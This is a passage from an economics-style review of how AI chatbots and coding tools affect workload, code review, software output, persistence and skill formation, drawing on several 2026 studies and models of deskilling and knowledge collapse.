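Some of the time saved went to work that the chatbots had created. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 percent had a new workload because of them. About 8 percent had entirely new tasks, compared with around 18 percent where employers promoted or supported the tools. Checking AI output and making sure that people use it properly made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into existing work made up another 26 percent. Among people who had never used a chatbot at work, 4 percent had extra work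 because of one. This rose to 10 percent among teachers, mostly from dealing with students' use of AI.

### A firm where nobody asked for more

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found much more change when they studied one workplace closely. Over eight months, Ye regularly observed work at an American technology company with about 200 employees, attended meetings and interviewed more than 40 people. The company gave staff broad access to AI tools but did not require them to use any, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds*.

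In an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school, Ye described three changes. People took on work that others used to do or that nobody would have tried. Product designers, for example, began to write code. People also sent requests to AI tools at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled their pauses. They worked on several tasks at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

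Most of this was voluntary, and people described working with AI as exciting in the moment. Looking back over longer periods, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye attributes this to colleagues and managers getting used to the faster pace, which made the extra effort the normal standard without any manager having to announce a higher target.

The study is good evidence that work can expand in this way, and it captures details that payroll records and email logs miss, such as a request typed during lunch. It can't show how common this is or how many hours it adds. Ranganathan and Ye studied a single firm, in an industry unusually enthusiastic about AI, and had no similar firm without the tools for comparison. Fast-growing technology companies also tend to ask more of their staff over time whether or not they use AI.

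The Danish and Californian findings may both be right, since a worker could produce more, take on new tasks and answer a few messages at night without any change in her recorded hours. The findings may also differ because the amount of available work differs. A software company always has another feature to build, which means a high $\varepsilon$ in the earlier formula, while an accountant has a fixed number of accounts to close.

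### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which the team merges into the product once someone approves it. The study uses records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including when each began to use AI.

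The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little in the month of the order itself. In the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect on its users, a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started to use AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time in early 2026, and the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused. The size of the main estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

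The table compares the company's figures before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Days per month with recorded activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Activity outside office hours | 7% | 11% |
| Size of the typical pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
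| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Developers worked somewhat more. They were active on about one extra day a month, and a larger share of their activity fell outside office hours, a milder version of what Ye saw. But He and colleagues estimate that extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Even that is probably too high, because each additional pull request is time-stamped and can make another day look active. Developers also did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew. The records don't show how hard anyone worked within the day.

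The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of code reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Overall, the number of pull requests that got a written comment from a person must have risen by about two thirds, little more than the increase in reviewers. Each reviewer therefore seems to have done the same amount of careful review as before, while the share of code that received it nearly halved.

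Models of AI advice predict this fall in checking effort, but in those models people check less because the AI is usually right. Here they also had more to check and little reason to check carefully, since the target counted merged pull requests and careful reviews delayed them. The company could have set a target for reviews as well, as He and colleagues recommend.

Code quality doesn't seem to have declined so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging code written by AI. These rough measures would miss faults that take longer to appear or that make the code harder to maintain. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than others of the same size by the same person, perhaps because reviewers had to work harder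 to understand them.

### From more code to more software

The company measured its success partway through the production process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the process to its end. They use records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier.

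Programmers produced more code with more autonomous tools. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases (finished versions that others can use) rose by only 30 percent.

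Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 means not easily at all. A simplified version with two equally important inputs shows what follows from it. Let $A$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human effort on the later stages, both starting at 1. Output is

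$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI raises $A$ to 2.8, matching the 180 percent increase in commits, and $H$ stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26 percent. But an extra unit of human effort on the later stages now raises output by about 2.4 times as much as before, so AI strongly complements that effort while replacing the effort of writing code.

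Developers therefore have a reason to move time from writing code to reviewing and releasing it if they gain from finished software, but not if their employer rewards them for the amount of code, as the software company did. Neither study measured how individual developers divided their hours, so they don't show how much time shifted. The 30 percent rise in releases could reflect some extra effort on the later stages, AI help with those stages, or less care over each release.

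The developers in this study also chose to adopt the tools, but Demirer and colleagues found no sign that they were speeding up before they did. The study's estimate for the earliest tools can be compared with a controlled experiment on the same kind of tool. Most of the data come from public projects, so they largely leave out the internal software that most companies write.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more modestly in Google's Play Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps find hardly any users. The added apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If they are poor, part of the effort that AI saved on writing code went into software that almost nobody wanted, and all of it would still appear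 as higher productivity in developers' activity records.

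## Persistence and skill after working with AI

Workers build skill through practice, so saving effort with AI today can change what they are able to do next year. Skill affects both how much a worker produces in an hour and how well she can check a tool. In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker whose checking ability fell from 0.25 to 0.15 through lack of practice would stop checking, and would then practise even less.

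### When the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. They randomly gave about half of them a chatbot based on GPT-5 for a series of problems, while the control group worked without AI. The chatbot had each solution in advance, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they earned a flat fee regardless of their answers.

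The first two experiments used fraction problems, such as adding two fractions and multiplying the result by a third fraction. The last experiment used pairs of short texts with a multiple-choice question. The table covers the three test problems, and its last two rows show the share solved divided by the share attempted.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
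|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Right when they answered, after AI | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| Right when they answered, control group | 83% | 83% | 90% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 controls. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short warm-up before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 and was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). In the reading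 experiment, both differences were significant.

Skipping, which seems to show less willingness to work, explains less than half of the lower scores after AI use in the reading experiment. If people who had used AI had skipped as rarely as the control group, and had done as well on the extra problems as on those they attempted, they would have solved about 82 percent instead of 76, closing 6 points of the 13-point gap. Skipping probably explains fewer than 6 points, because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, which could reflect carelessness or less skill.

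Lack of practice probably explains part of the gap in fractions. The controls had worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one, whose answer people with AI may have only copied. Practice explains less of the gap in reading, since five questions can't teach an adult much about understanding a text.

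The drop could also come from the disruption of losing the tool. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the control group in the last two experiments a side panel of tips and removed it before the test too. This rules out the change of screen as the cause. But the panel held only general advice or solutions that people had already seen, so losing it is very different from losing a source of instant correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched AI finish a problem in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder. In the earlier model of effort, this would raise the cost $c(e)$ without changing what the worker can do.

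The experiments did not test people again a day later, so they can't separate a temporary disruption from lost practice. They also did not pay for correct answers, so they can't show whether people could still do the work when they had a reason to. Without either check, they don't show that an employee with a stake in the result would give up sooner.

In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the chatbot. Each warm-up score below is the group's test score minus its reported change.

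| | People | Solved, warm-up | Solved, test | Skipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use the chatbot | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The whole loss was among people who asked for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the problems from the start. The groups had similar warm-up scores, but the warm-up was too easy to reveal much about motivation.

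### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that programmers learn on the job. Their 52 participants were programmers, nearly all with at least four years of experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All had written instructions and web search, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

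Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The paper's headline figure of 17 percent is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the group with AI scored about a quarter lower than the group without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference is significant ($p = 0.01$), but its size is uncertain because each group had 26 people.

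The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may hide part of the gain, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and they had more errors specific to the Trio library. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught them how the library works. If so, people who use AI get less practice at finding faults, a skill they need to check its code.

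Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
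| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. The better learners took about 23 minutes, compared with 24 for the others. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it didn't help, so time and keystrokes were no guide to who was learning. The groups are tiny, though, and better programmers may simply ask better questions.

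The incentives also favoured shortcuts. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, and nobody needed Trio afterwards. Some participants who had AI wrote that they had been lazy and wished they had paid more attention. An employee who will use a library for years has more reason to learn it, unless a deadline or an output target encourages shortcuts.

There is much less evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that company records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a change in how newer cohorts of users practise, but its tests don't establish that AI caused it.

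### How lost practice can lower output

Aouad and colleagues work out what happens if this loss of practice continues for years. They let the worker's skill in their basic model change over time. She moves up a level at a rate that rises with her effort, and slips down a level at a fixed rate regardless of effort. When she chooses how hard to work, she doesn't consider the effect on her later skill.

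Suppose each unit of input to a task is worth 1.2 up to 2 units and 0.8 beyond that, and each unit of effort has a disutility of 1. Nobody will then work to raise input above 2 units. A novice's skill supplies no input, while an expert's supplies 4 units, so experts make no extra effort. Novices become experts at a rate $\lambda$ of 5 percent a year plus 10 percent for each unit of effort, and experts become novices again at a rate $\mu$ of 25 percent a year. The long-run share of experts is $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$.

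| Units the tool supplies | Novice's effort | Share of experts | Novice's output | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 16.7% | 2.4 | 5.6 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 16.7% | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.73 |

A better tool never lowers the output of a novice or an expert, but improving it from 1 unit to 2 lowers average output because fewer novices become experts. A manager who compared people of equal skill would miss the loss. Aouad and colleagues liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

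Output falls only if effort matters enough for learning and skill fades fast enough. In the example, output would not fall if experts lost their skill at less than about 0.7 percent a year. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem to arise with advanced and newly learned skills rather than basic ones, which people rarely forget. The fall in the example also occurs only over a narrow range of AI help. Once the tool supplies more than about 2.3 units, average output is higher than without AI, although five workers in six are novices.

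Aouad and colleagues find that when workers think ahead, novices work harder to build skill, but a better tool can still lower output. A more doubtful assumption is that experts lose skill at the same rate whether or not they use it. If practice also slowed forgetting, a tool that did the experts' work would make them lose skill faster, and the loss of output could be larger.

### How a workforce can split

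The tool in that example always works. Aouad and colleagues also study a tool that sometimes fails, whose users get better at spotting failures as their skill grows. They show that a workforce can then split into a low-skill group and a high-skill group, with few people in between.

In this example, the earlier task costs 0.7 in effort and is worth 1, and a tool does all of it 40 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. Workers have one of three skill levels, which cover 10, 20 and 50 percent of the task without effort. As before, novices can't tell whether the tool has worked, so they leave the task to it, while the other two groups can always tell. Intermediate workers do the missing 80 percent whenever the tool fails, for an average effort of 0.48.

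If workers move up a skill level at a rate of 5 percent a year plus 50 percent for each unit of effort, and move down at 10 percent, then novices move up at 5 percent and intermediate workers at 29 percent. Novices therefore move up more slowly than intermediate workers move down, while intermediate workers move up faster than experts move down. In the long run, 34 percent of workers are novices, 17 percent are intermediate and 49 percent are experts. Without the tool, everyone would do the whole task, and 4 percent would be novices and 79 percent experts. With the tool, average output falls from 1 to 0.82, and novices account for the whole loss.

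Workers split into two skill groups only if the tool is unreliable and they get better at checking its output as they gain skill. If everyone could check equally well, most would gather around a single skill level. Skill must also fade at a rate between the two rates at which workers gain it, here 5 and 29 percent. In the model, workers can move between the groups, so a novice isn't stuck, but she gains skill slowly because the tool takes away her reason to practise. An employer could prevent the split by teaching novices to recognise the tool's failures.

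### Effort that adds to shared knowledge

A worker's effort can also teach other people. A programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public website helps every programmer who later has the same problem, but gains little from posting it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when AI gives people answers to their own problems and they stop producing knowledge for others.

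In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the worker has a good enough grasp of both general knowledge and her particular case. A doctor, for instance, has to understand the disease and the patient. Let $X$ be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, $y_0$ the precision of what she already knows about the case, $e$ what her effort adds and $a$ what the AI adds. If $G$ is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth, and $g$ is the slope of $G$, she chooses the effort at which

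$$G(X)\,g(y_0+e+a) = e^{1/\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the extra chance of success from a little more effort, and the right side is the extra cost of that effort. A more accurate AI raises $a$, which lowers the left side because $g$ falls as precision rises, so AI substitutes for effort. Better shared knowledge raises the left side because understanding the patient is more useful to a doctor who understands the disease, so shared knowledge complements effort.

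A worker's effort also adds a little to $X$, the shared knowledge available to later workers, but nobody pays her for that. Some of this knowledge goes out of date in every period. If AI leads everyone to work less, $X$ shrinks, which gives the next generation less reason to work, and $X$ shrinks further.

How much a better AI reduces shared knowledge depends on $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is below 4, a better AI lowers the long-run stock of knowledge, but never to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4 and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero whatever its starting level. Decisions then fail even though the AI's advice on each case is excellent. If accuracy is below the threshold, knowledge can still collapse in a community that starts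 with too little, and a better AI raises the starting level needed to avoid this.

An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds very strongly to its reward. At 5, halving the reward would cut effort to one thirty-second of its former level. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment reduced their effort by only about a tenth when they saw the AI's probabilities, though that experiment didn't measure the elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues note that effort responds less where institutions set a minimum, such as the years of training that doctors need. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often leaving out this condition.

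Welfare can fall even without collapse, however. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, long-run welfare falls once the AI is accurate enough, whatever the elasticity. Moderate accuracy can raise welfare, and better ways of sharing what people learn always do. Based on this, a summary from the MIT Stone Center proposes a moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That is a drastic policy to base on a model whose worst outcome depends on such a high elasticity.

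Two other assumptions make the model's predictions more pessimistic. The basic version assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI produces some knowledge, the worst outcome is a low stock of knowledge rather than none. The model also assumes that each generation leaves before the next arrives. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations would change the results on stability. In a workplace, the older generation would be senior colleagues who still teach what they learned before AI.

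Some evidence supports the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. But the decline in posts doesn't measure how much useful knowledge the site lost, since many of the missing questions may have been routine.

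### Tools that prompt practice, and skills that stop mattering

AI can also make people practise more. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which AI tutoring improved learning, including a study of a maths tutor in Ghana and another in which students learned more with an AI tutor than through active learning in class. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse once they no longer had it, though a version built to guide students reduced some of the harm. The tool's design therefore matters as well as how much help it gives.

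People don't necessarily choose the kind of AI help that teaches them. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants were told they could ask for hints, answers or solutions, and 61 percent mainly asked for answers. Learning takes effort now, and someone on a flat fee gains nothing from it later. An employer who wants staff to keep learning would probably have to require guided help, pay people to use it or give them time for it, much as she would have to pay for careful checking.

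The more basic objection is that if the tool is always there, performance without it no longer matters. Few people worry that accountants add up columns more slowly than they did before spreadsheets. In the two-state example, a good enough tool raises output even though most experts have gone. Shen and Tamkin also describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science tasks with AI but couldn't do them afterwards without it. They had not lost a skill, and the tool let them do work they couldn't do before.

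Liu and colleagues argue that people need skills such as fractions and careful reading to learn harder ones, so a child who skips them can't go on to algebra. This argument is stronger for schools than for most offices. For an adult, losing a skill matters mainly if the part of the job that AI leaves to her still uses it. A programmer who reviews the AI's code could safely forget how to write it from memory, but she needs to know how to find faults in it, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in that skill.

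Workers and employers may also disagree about which skills matter. An employer who expects to keep the tool loses little when a worker can't work without it. But the worker may want to move to a firm that doesn't have the tool, or to one that pays for what she can do herself. If her skill has faded, her outside option is worse, and in Fahn and colleagues' model this makes her employer more likely to offer her the bad job.
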